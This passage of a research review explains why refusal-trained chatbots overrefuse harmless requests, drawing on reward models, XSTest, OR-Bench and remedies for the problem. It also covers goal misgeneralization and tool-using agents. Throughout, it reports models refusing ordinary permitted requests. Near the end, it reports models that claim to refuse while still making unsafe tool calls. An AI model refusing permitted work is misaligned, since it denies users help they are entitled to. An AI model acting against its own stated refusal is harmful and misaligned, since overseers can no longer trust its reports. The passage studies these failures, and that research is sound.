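In the two-weight model, training on harmful comparisons never changes the difference between *w₁* and *w₂*, so the final weights always depend on the starting ones. Suppose the weights begin at −4 and 4, giving a harmless margin of −4 and no preference about harmful requests. By the time the harmful margin reaches 6, the weights are −1 and 7. The harmless margin is then −1, so the reward model still favours helping the shed owner, a preference it learned from whatever came before the refusals.

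Real reward models appear to keep such marks. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They checked how each one scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and proved durable.

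These experiments concerned single words, not refusals. But if the starting model influences scores even where preference data exist, it probably influences them more for requests that the data leave out.

The pretrained model matters again when developers use the reward to train a chatbot. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the chatbot before this stage. The penalty is a number *τ* times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

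The best chatbot under this objective has a simple form, which Christian and colleagues also use:

*P(y | x) is proportional to P_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)*.

It works like Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the only responses are refusing and answering in full, the odds of refusing are

*odds after training = odds before training × exp(m(x) / τ)*.

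Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of refusing B1, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 99. With the learned margin of 3 and a penalty of 1, training multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20, and the chatbot refuses about 17% of the time. With the same reward model and a penalty of 0.5, training multiplies them by e⁶, or about 403, and the chatbot refuses about 80% of the time.

A developer might set the penalty high to protect the shed owner, but that would weaken refusals of harmful requests too. If the reference model also refuses H1 only 1% of the time, the margins of 6 and 3 give these results:

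| Penalty *τ* | Refuses H1 | Refuses B1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 4% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 0.25 | More than 99.99% | 99.9% |

No row in the table looks good, because a penalty low enough for the chatbot to refuse H1 reliably also makes it refuse the shed owner four times out of five.

A better prior helps. If the reference model already refused H1 half the time, training with a penalty of 1 would raise that rate to 99.8% and leave refusals of B1 at 17%. The reference model would then supply much of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the reward model failed to learn.

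### Demonstrations also yield a reward

Developers usually fine-tune the chatbot on demonstrations, without a reward model. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that this supervised fine-tuning is also a form of reward learning.

Before choosing the next token *a* in state *s* (the text so far), the language model computes a number *Q(s, a)* for each candidate. It turns these numbers into probabilities by the rule

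*log P(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*, where *V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)*,

and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Inverse Q-learning is a method of inverse reinforcement learning that reads the same *Q* as a forecast of future reward. The reward for a token is then whatever part of *Q* the value of the next state doesn't account for:

*r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)*.

The method looks for a *Q* that makes the demonstration's total reward high compared with *V* at the start of the response. When we add up the rewards along a demonstration, each *V* in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. They cancel, and what remains is the sum of *log P(a | s)*, which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximises. (The result assumes that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, and that the method adds no further restriction on the reward.)

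A chatbot fine-tuned on refusals therefore has an implicit reward function. Li and colleagues note that this kind of reward is unique only up to shaping, meaning that reward can be shifted between tokens without changing the best behaviour. That ambiguity is harmless for choosing responses, but the problem with B1 remains because its implicit reward comes from how the network happened to generalize.

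Extracting that reward also requires choosing a baseline. Li and colleagues point out that using log-probabilities directly as rewards favours short responses, since a log-probability is never positive and each extra token lowers the total. As a baseline, they subtract the log-probability that an earlier, half-trained version of the model gives the same token.

For refusals, the choice of baseline can change whether answering or refusing has the higher reward. If fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on B1 from 1% to 17%, a reward based only on the final probabilities would be 1.6 points higher for answering, because the model still answers most of the time. A reward based on the change from the starting model would be 3 points higher for refusing. Training further on this second reward would produce more refusals, even though the model it was derived from usually helps.

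Zeng and colleagues learn a separate reward model from demonstrations. Their method alternates between training a chatbot on the current reward and updating the reward. Each update raises the score of the demonstrated responses and lowers the score of the chatbot's own. If the demonstrations were refusals of H1, the chatbot's early responses would mostly be answers, so the updates would resemble comparisons in which refusal is preferred. Once the chatbot always refused, its responses would match the demonstrations, and the two changes would cancel out. The method therefore has a stopping point that the Bradley–Terry loss lacks, but it still never compares responses to B1.

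The form of the reward also affects how it generalizes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares implicit reward models, which compute scores from a language model's probabilities, with explicit ones, which have a dedicated scoring component. When both were trained on the same data with the same loss, the implicit models relied more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalized worse. This is a concern for rewards learned from refusals, because the wording of refusals hardly varies.

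### An early experiment with harmlessness data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first large experiments on training chatbots to be both helpful and harmless. They asked crowdworkers to talk with a language model and compare two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for ordinary assistance and picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The other response was then used as the preferred one in training.

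Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, always using 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind scored much worse than chance on the other.

If harmlessness training had left the network's other preferences untouched, the network should have scored about 50% on the helpfulness comparisons. Its score was well below that, which means it learned something that applied to ordinary requests and favored less helpful responses, as a positive *w₁* would. The parallel is loose, though, because most helpfulness comparisons pair a better answer with a worse one and don't involve a refusal.

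Many early chatbots in the project gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and learning when to use it was easier than learning to be helpful.

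Bai and colleagues also blamed how they had collected the data. Because workers always continued with the more harmful response, the conversations got worse as they went on, and the data rarely included an excellent reply to a harmful request. They had hoped for a chatbot that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts when training the chatbot.

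### Fifty-four small reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) comes closer to testing the two-weight model. They trained 54 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data. They started from six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and trained each on the harmlessness data, the helpfulness data or both, with three random seeds for each combination.

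Their tests included pairs of responses to prompts from XSTest, the suite that contains the Python question. Some prompts call for a refusal and others only sound as if they do. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the appropriate response higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Correct when it should refuse | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
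| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The models trained only on harmlessness scored the refusal higher on nearly 99% of the prompts that should be refused and about 94% of those that shouldn't, so they had come close to learning "refuse always". The similarity to the 0.998 and 0.953 in the two-weight example is a coincidence, since the margin of 6 was arbitrary. But the 94% does support the example, because it is far above the 50% we would expect from guessing if training hadn't affected how the models scored responses to harmless requests.

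There is a complication, which is that the harmlessness data are not purely refusals. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited them in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelling about 4,200 of the preferred conversations by hand:

- In 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- In 44.5%, it failed to do the task, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
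- In 43.7%, the preferred response was itself harmful, and won only because the alternative was worse.

The reward models therefore learned to favour refusals even though clear refusals were a small minority of the preferred responses in their training data. They may have learned a broader preference, such as one for responses that engage less with the request, which would also lead them to score refusals highly.

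Some of the prompts were harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues found crowdworkers asking what someone would write with alphabet soup, or whether time only flows forward. If an evasive reply won such a comparison, the reward model was trained directly to prefer evasion on a harmless request. Part of the 94% could come from such examples, though the audit doesn't show how many there were.

Adding the helpfulness data raised the score on prompts that deserve an answer from 5.76% to 63.91%, still well below the 91.36% achieved with helpfulness data alone. The two halves of the data may be too different for one to correct the other. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpful half contained many conversations about food, while the harmless half focused more on slurs and crime. The halves shared only one topic, the interaction between worker and model, so the helpful half may contain few answers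 to requests that merely sound violent.

Tanwar and Atanasova offer another explanation, that the two kinds of training compete for the same parts of the network. About half of the neurons most active on helpfulness data in one model were also among the most active on harmlessness data in the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model, the helpful and harmless versions tended to move its safety test scores in opposite directions.

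They also switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data in the harmlessness-only models. The score rose by 27 points on prompts that deserve an answer and fell by 27 on prompts that deserve a refusal. Weakening a general preference for refusing would produce this pattern, because *w₁* appears in both margins. But Tanwar and Atanasova also found that switching off neurons moved all the scores closer to zero, which could move both results towards guessing even if the models had no such preference.

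Larger reward models may handle mixed data better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggested that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

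## Why do models trained on refusals turn down harmless requests?

The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on harmlessness data nearly always gave refusals the higher score, even when the request deserved an answer. Most experiments on overrefusal instead study chatbots fine-tuned directly on demonstrations. These chatbots have only an implicit reward, so researchers count how often the chatbots refuse requests they should answer.

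*OR-Bench* (2024), a large benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, counts a refusal as overrefusal whenever the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. This includes borderline cases, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

### The first measurements

In 2023, many open models would help with almost anything. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tested how many safety examples it would take to change that. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and responses from Alpaca, a public dataset. The safety examples were based on questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of which were refusals.

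Bianchi and colleagues found that without safety examples in training, 44 of a model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples substantially reduced harmful responses and barely changed scores on general benchmarks. But when the researchers tried 50 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of them.

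That model was trained on ten general examples for every safety example, so it wasn't short of helpful data overall. Bianchi and colleagues guessed that the data contained too few harmless requests that look harmful, like the 50 in the test.

Models also sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests whose grammatical form differed from their training examples. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions did.

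The 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest*, the suite that includes B2 (the Python process). The full version has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, including figures of speech, definitions, historical events and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which are safe prompts changed as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

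| Model, 2023 | Safe prompts: full + partial refusals | Unsafe prompts: full + partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system message | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system message | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |

*XSTest* attributes refusals of harmless requests to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words like "kill" whatever the rest of the sentence means. This is plausible, but Meta hadn't published Llama 2's training data, so nobody could check whether those words had appeared mainly in harmful requests. Some refusals also don't fit this explanation well. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 refused to give advice on killing people "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had evidently registered the context.

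### What is left when the harm is removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) wanted to see what a model learns to refuse besides harm. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep only those. For example, a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new version, they generated another.

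They also paraphrased these harmless remainders at three distances. A close paraphrase kept every person, object and action, a medium one could drop one of them, and a distant one could drop any number. The distant version of the filing cabinet request is about how to safely obtain documents from an office and leaves out the cabinet.

The main test used a version of Llama 3 that someone had already modified not to refuse. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals, either alone or mixed with general helpful examples. In the mixture, refusals had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and helpful examples had 0.8. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the model then refused:

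| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and helpful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a training request | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Medium paraphrase | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Distant paraphrase | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the model learned to associate refusing with the harmless parts of the training requests, which they call refusal triggers. The "refusals only" column is weak evidence for this, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would produce nearly the same numbers. The last column is better evidence because, with helpful data added, the refusal rate falls by 26 points as the wording moves away from the training requests, so resemblance clearly matters. But the model still refused nearly half of the distant paraphrases, which often have little in common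 with the originals.

In a second analysis, Xue and colleagues measured how similarly a model represents different requests internally. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for each token it reads, and two lists are similar if they point in roughly the same direction. The researchers compared the lists at the last token of each request, from the fifteenth layer onwards, and averaged the similarity across layers. For each everyday harmless request they took from a collection called Koala, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar remainders. The requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest remainders than the requests it answered were to theirs.

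This supports the idea that models refuse requests similar to those they were trained to refuse, though it can't show that the harmless parts cause the refusals. A remainder keeps most of the wording of its harmful original, so a request close to the remainder will usually be close to the original too.

### 248 examples against 22,000

If the harmless parts of harmful requests have come to trigger refusals, the obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of answering them. Xue and colleagues made 248 helpful training examples from these harmless parts and compared them with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, keeping the refusals in the training data the same.

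| Test, with the same Llama 3 model | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM-8k), refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database tasks (SQL-1k), refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Everyday requests (Koala), refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts, refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests, complied with | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

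Training on the matched examples gave far better results on every harmless test, with about a ninetieth of the data. But the model also complied with nearly six times as many harmful SorryBench requests. It still refused 59% of the hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 17% before any safety training.

The maths result is the strangest. Grade-school arithmetic doesn't sound dangerous, and 248 examples about things like filing cabinets don't teach it. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical words such as "inject" and "drop" are easy to separate from their sinister meanings. That might explain the database tasks, but it hardly explains the maths.

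Another possibility is that general examples let the model take a shortcut. Alpaca's instructions differ from harmful requests in subject, tone and format, so a model can tell the two groups apart by these features alone. If it learned to answer whatever looked like Alpaca and refuse the rest, it could refuse a maths problem in a different format. This shortcut isn't available with matched examples, which differ from their harmful counterparts in little except the harm.

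Another result from Xue and colleagues fits this explanation. When they made the helpful examples from medium or distant paraphrases instead, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56% and 60.34%, about as bad as with Alpaca. Compliance with harmful SorryBench requests fell to around 4%. Helpful examples that are close to the harmful ones seem to reduce needless refusals the most, but also to weaken warranted refusals the most.

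The trade-off was less favourable when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Matched examples cut refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 98.48% to 57.09%, but compliance with SorryBench requests rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. The model refused no maths problems when trained with either kind of helpful data, so safety training doesn't inevitably cause the collapse shown in the table.

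All these figures come from searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude way to detect refusals. The *XSTest* paper compared a similar method with human judgment and found it off by as much as 29.5 points. The method even counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear". Errors of that size could easily account for the rise from 1.36% to 7.95%, but not for the drop from 95.75% to 0.99%, so the remedy's drawback is less certain than its benefit.

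### How refusing spreads during training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a quantity *K* to describe how much fine-tuning on one request changes a model's response to another. If a training step teaches the model to refuse request *x*, the chance of refusing another request *x′* changes roughly in proportion to

*K(x′, x)*,

which measures how much the weight changes that affect the response to *x* also affect the response to *x′*. In the two-weight model, *K* for a harmful and a harmless request was half of *K* for two harmful ones, so the harmless refusal margin grew half as fast.

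Lu and colleagues repeated the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* recipe on three newer models, using 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. They estimated *K* for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. *K* was especially high between the harmful prompts and their lookalikes, and stayed high throughout fine-tuning. Ordinary training therefore kept increasing refusals of the lookalikes without teaching the model to distinguish them from harmful prompts.

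For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total probability that the smallest model assigned to a list of stock refusals reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The model would still usually have described the hurricane, so a test that records only its most likely response would not have shown the change. Across 300 ordinary prompts, the probability of refusing also rose sharply during training.

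The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before ordinary safety training. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, along with 500 harmful prompts. Training pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart at a middle layer and keeps the later layers fixed. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model refuses or answers.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues added XSTest lookalikes to the usual training data, paired with answers. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model answered and the share of harmful prompts that it handled safely:

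| Model and training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answered lookalikes added | 74% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive refinement | 93% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 79% | 59% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, answered lookalikes added | 84% | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B, contrastive refinement | 93% | 85% | 91% |

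The XSTest column overstates how well both remedies work, because they used XSTest prompts in training. OR-Bench is a fairer test, and contrastive refinement also did best there. Contrastive refinement slightly reduced general ability. Llama 3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%, and an automated judge preferred the refined model's responses to the ordinary model's 46% of the time.

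### Missing examples, alarming words or the training process?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for overrefusal. One is missing support, meaning that the training data contain no answers to requests like B1 (the locked shed) and B2, so nothing corrects a model that refuses them. This seems to be only part of the cause. Adding the 248 matched examples helped a great deal, but Lu and colleagues' Qwen model still refused about a quarter of the XSTest prompts after training on answers to prompts from the same suite.

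Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found the same thing with a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned models on correct responses to 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. Some of those 100 came from the hard OR-Bench set. Llama 2 7B then answered 66% of the other prompts from that set, up from 26%, but Gemma 7B's rate fell from 62% to 58% despite training on correct responses to the same kind of prompt.

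Missing support also can't explain why the models err toward refusal, because refusals of other requests are as consistent with answering B1 and B2 as with refusing them.

If alarming words were the cause, refusals should follow the words and leave everything else alone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, with responses that explained what was wrong with each harmful request. In each of five versions, they also put a stock refusal at the start of the response if the request contained a particular word. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word:

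| Word in the harmless question | Answered, stock refusal tied to another word (average) | Answered, stock refusal tied to this word |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88.5% | 72% |

Each word became more likely to cause a refusal when the training data linked it to one. But the effects are modest. With 50 questions per word, the 6-percentage-point drop for "money" is only three questions. Words also can't explain why models refuse school maths or become more likely to refuse to discuss hurricanes.

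The third explanation is the training process itself. If this explanation is right, refusing will spread to any request that uses enough of the same parts of the network as the harmful ones, whether or not it contains alarming words. Correct examples may not prevent this if the push towards refusing is stronger.

Chen and colleagues measured that push in Llama 2. The gradient of an example is the list of weight changes that would alter its loss fastest. Gradients from harmful examples closely resembled each other, probably because refusals are so repetitive, so their effects added up. Gradients from harmless examples pointed in many different directions. A training step on harmful examples changes the log-odds of refusing a lookalike by approximately

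*η (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful*,

where *η* is the step size, *g_harmful* is the average gradient from the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and answering the lookalike. The log-odds rise if the harmful gradient overlaps more with refusing than with answering, and Chen and colleagues found that it did.

Their remedy removes the part of each lookalike's gradient that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. It also trains the model to represent harmful requests and lookalikes distinctly. With this remedy, Llama 2 7B answered 77% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and Gemma 7B answered 70%, with no loss of safety compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These results support their explanation only indirectly, because the remedy does not change the harmful gradients, which supposedly cause the problem.

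Another of Kim and Kim's experiments gives more direct evidence that repetition matters. They varied the opening of the responses to harmful requests but kept the explanations that followed the same. The model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when the responses opened with a standard refusal, 55% when they opened with one of 15 differently worded refusals, and 71% when they gave only the reasons, with no refusal sentence. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44%. That phrase isn't a refusal, so the lower answer rate seems to come largely from giving every response to a harmful request the same opening.

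Of the three explanations, the training process accounts for the most. Missing support makes the mistake possible, but only the training process explains why the model refuses and why a few correct examples may not stop it. Alarming words are probably part of what harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes share inside the network. One weakness of the training explanation is that researchers must measure this overlap in each model before they can predict which requests it will refuse. They have also measured it mostly in models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading assistants.

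### How often do current models overrefuse?

Anthropic's recent models refuse very few harmless requests in the company's own tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them, mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

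| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71% | 99.27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.06% | 97.84% |

Mythos Preview refused fewer harmless requests but was slightly less safe, almost entirely because it failed on more than a quarter of harmful requests about illegal and controlled substances. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits both kinds of error together because a model can reduce one by increasing the other.

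These rates aren't comparable with the figures of 59% or higher on the hard OR-Bench prompts, which were chosen because strong models struggle with them. Anthropic also changes its tests from one report to the next, so small differences between reports mean little.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's rate of refusing harmless requests was among the lowest of any recent model. But in June, it had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in coding tests related to cybersecurity, and also refused more harmless ones.

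Some refusals also don't come from the assistant's own training. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has separate classifiers that screen for dangerous uses, and some requests go to a weaker model instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one independent evaluation, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

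In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but would still block some harmless uses. The company had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

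## How can a model that refuses correctly in training still fail in new situations?

Users notice overrefusal because they don't get the help they wanted. A rule learned from refusals can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. For example, a chatbot could refuse H1 (the neighbour's lock), H2 (the threat to a colleague) and every other harmful request in its training data, then help with a fraud that looks nothing like any of them.

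This failure is called misgeneralization. The model behaves competently in a new situation but follows a wrong rule that happened to fit the training data. The best-known demonstration comes from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (here, programs that learn by trial and error) to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which always lay at the far right, next to a wall, during training. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

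The agents still played competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned as many points as getting the coin, and it was probably easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

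Refusals can create the same ambiguity:

| | CoinRun | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Get the coin | Refuse harmful requests |
| Another rule that fits the training data | Go right | Refuse requests that look like the demonstrated ones |
| Where the second rule fails | The coin is somewhere else | A harmful request looks unfamiliar, or a harmless one looks familiar |

In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that mazes required more variety. An agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

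In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the training data didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. B1 (the locked shed) poses a similar choice, since a chatbot could decide based on the technique or on who gets hurt.

The CoinRun reward was hand-written and correct. But with refusals, the reward model can learn the wrong rule when it infers the reward, or the chatbot can learn the wrong rule when it trains on the reward model.

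Langosco and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between two parts of their CoinRun agent, the critic, which forecast future reward, and the actor, which chose the moves. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the actor had learned "go right". The result suggests that a chatbot could learn the wrong rule even from a reward model that had learned the right one, although a critic isn't quite a reward model.

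### Harm that looks unfamiliar

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a friendly message that appears to come from a bank and asks an elderly customer for her PIN. The request contains no violence and no alarming words. A chatbot that had learned to avoid harm and one that had learned to avoid alarming words would both have refused H1 and H2, but only the first would refuse this request.

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the intent that a request implies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that this works on openly malicious requests but can fail when users hide a harmful purpose in a request that seems innocent. The paper proposes safe-completion training, which judges the response instead and trains the model to be as helpful as it can without producing unsafe content. Compared with refusal training, this made models safer on requests with both harmless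 and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

The result fits the idea that refusal training teaches a model to refuse based on how a request looks. The evidence is indirect, though, because the comparison is between two training methods and doesn't include a test on kinds of harm missing from the training data.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a design closer to that test. The researchers used harmful requests of one kind to decide which of a model's weights to remove, after checking by hand that none of the requests belonged to a second kind. They then looked at how removing those weights affected responses to the second kind. They concluded that different types of harmful response share a mechanism inside the model.

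If a model produces different kinds of harmful responses through a shared mechanism, training it not to help with burglary might also suppress help with fraud, even without any examples of fraud. But a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse at the right moment. The same paper separately measures whether a model refuses a request, whether it can identify the request as harmful when asked, and whether it can explain why.

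### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Developers increasingly connect language models to tools, such as search engines and payment systems. To use a tool, the model writes a structured command, called a tool call, and other software carries it out.

Suppose a chatbot can order goods online, and someone asks it to buy whatever they need to get through the neighbour's lock. The chatbot could now respond by placing the order. The demonstrator never had that option, so the refusal of H1 doesn't show how it ranks against other responses. This gap in the responses covered by the training data could cause problems even if the data covered every request.

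A chatbot could also write that it can't help and place the order anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in scenarios designed to put pressure on their safeguards, and saw this in all six. They still found 219 such cases when the system message told the model to check that each action was authorized.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over. They wrote matching requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for ordinary chat and some for a model with tools. A program then checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data. The last two columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat:

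| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all system messages | Unsafe tool call, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It looks safest in the third column mainly because it rarely used tools.

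The wording also differed between the two settings, since the requests for models with tools named specific tools. Some of the gap could therefore come from the phrasing. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, avoided this by keeping each request the same and changing only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight models on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for AI agents. These are the refusal rates for four of them:

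| Model | Ordinary chat | Encouraged to use tools, but none available | Tools available, asked to reply in words | Tools available, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Encouragement alone made little difference. Refusals fell when the tools became available, and fell again when the instructions told the model to act. Across all eight models, the total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. (Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge refusals in chat and counted the relevant tool calls in the other setting, so small differences mean little.)

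Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the models' internal activity, whether or not the models had tools. But when the models had tools, the internal signal of harm had to be much stronger before they refused.

None of these experiments trained a model on refusals, so they don't show how far a particular set of refusals carries over. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. After training, they gave the models 296 new harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it.

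Fetching for harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still fetched the page at least 94.9% of the time when the task was a harmless summary. Training on written refusals can therefore affect actions that don't appear in the training data. But these three models still fetched some pages for harmful requests, and the other four models didn't separate harmful from harmless requests as clearly. Two of those four also stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, which is a form of overrefusal.

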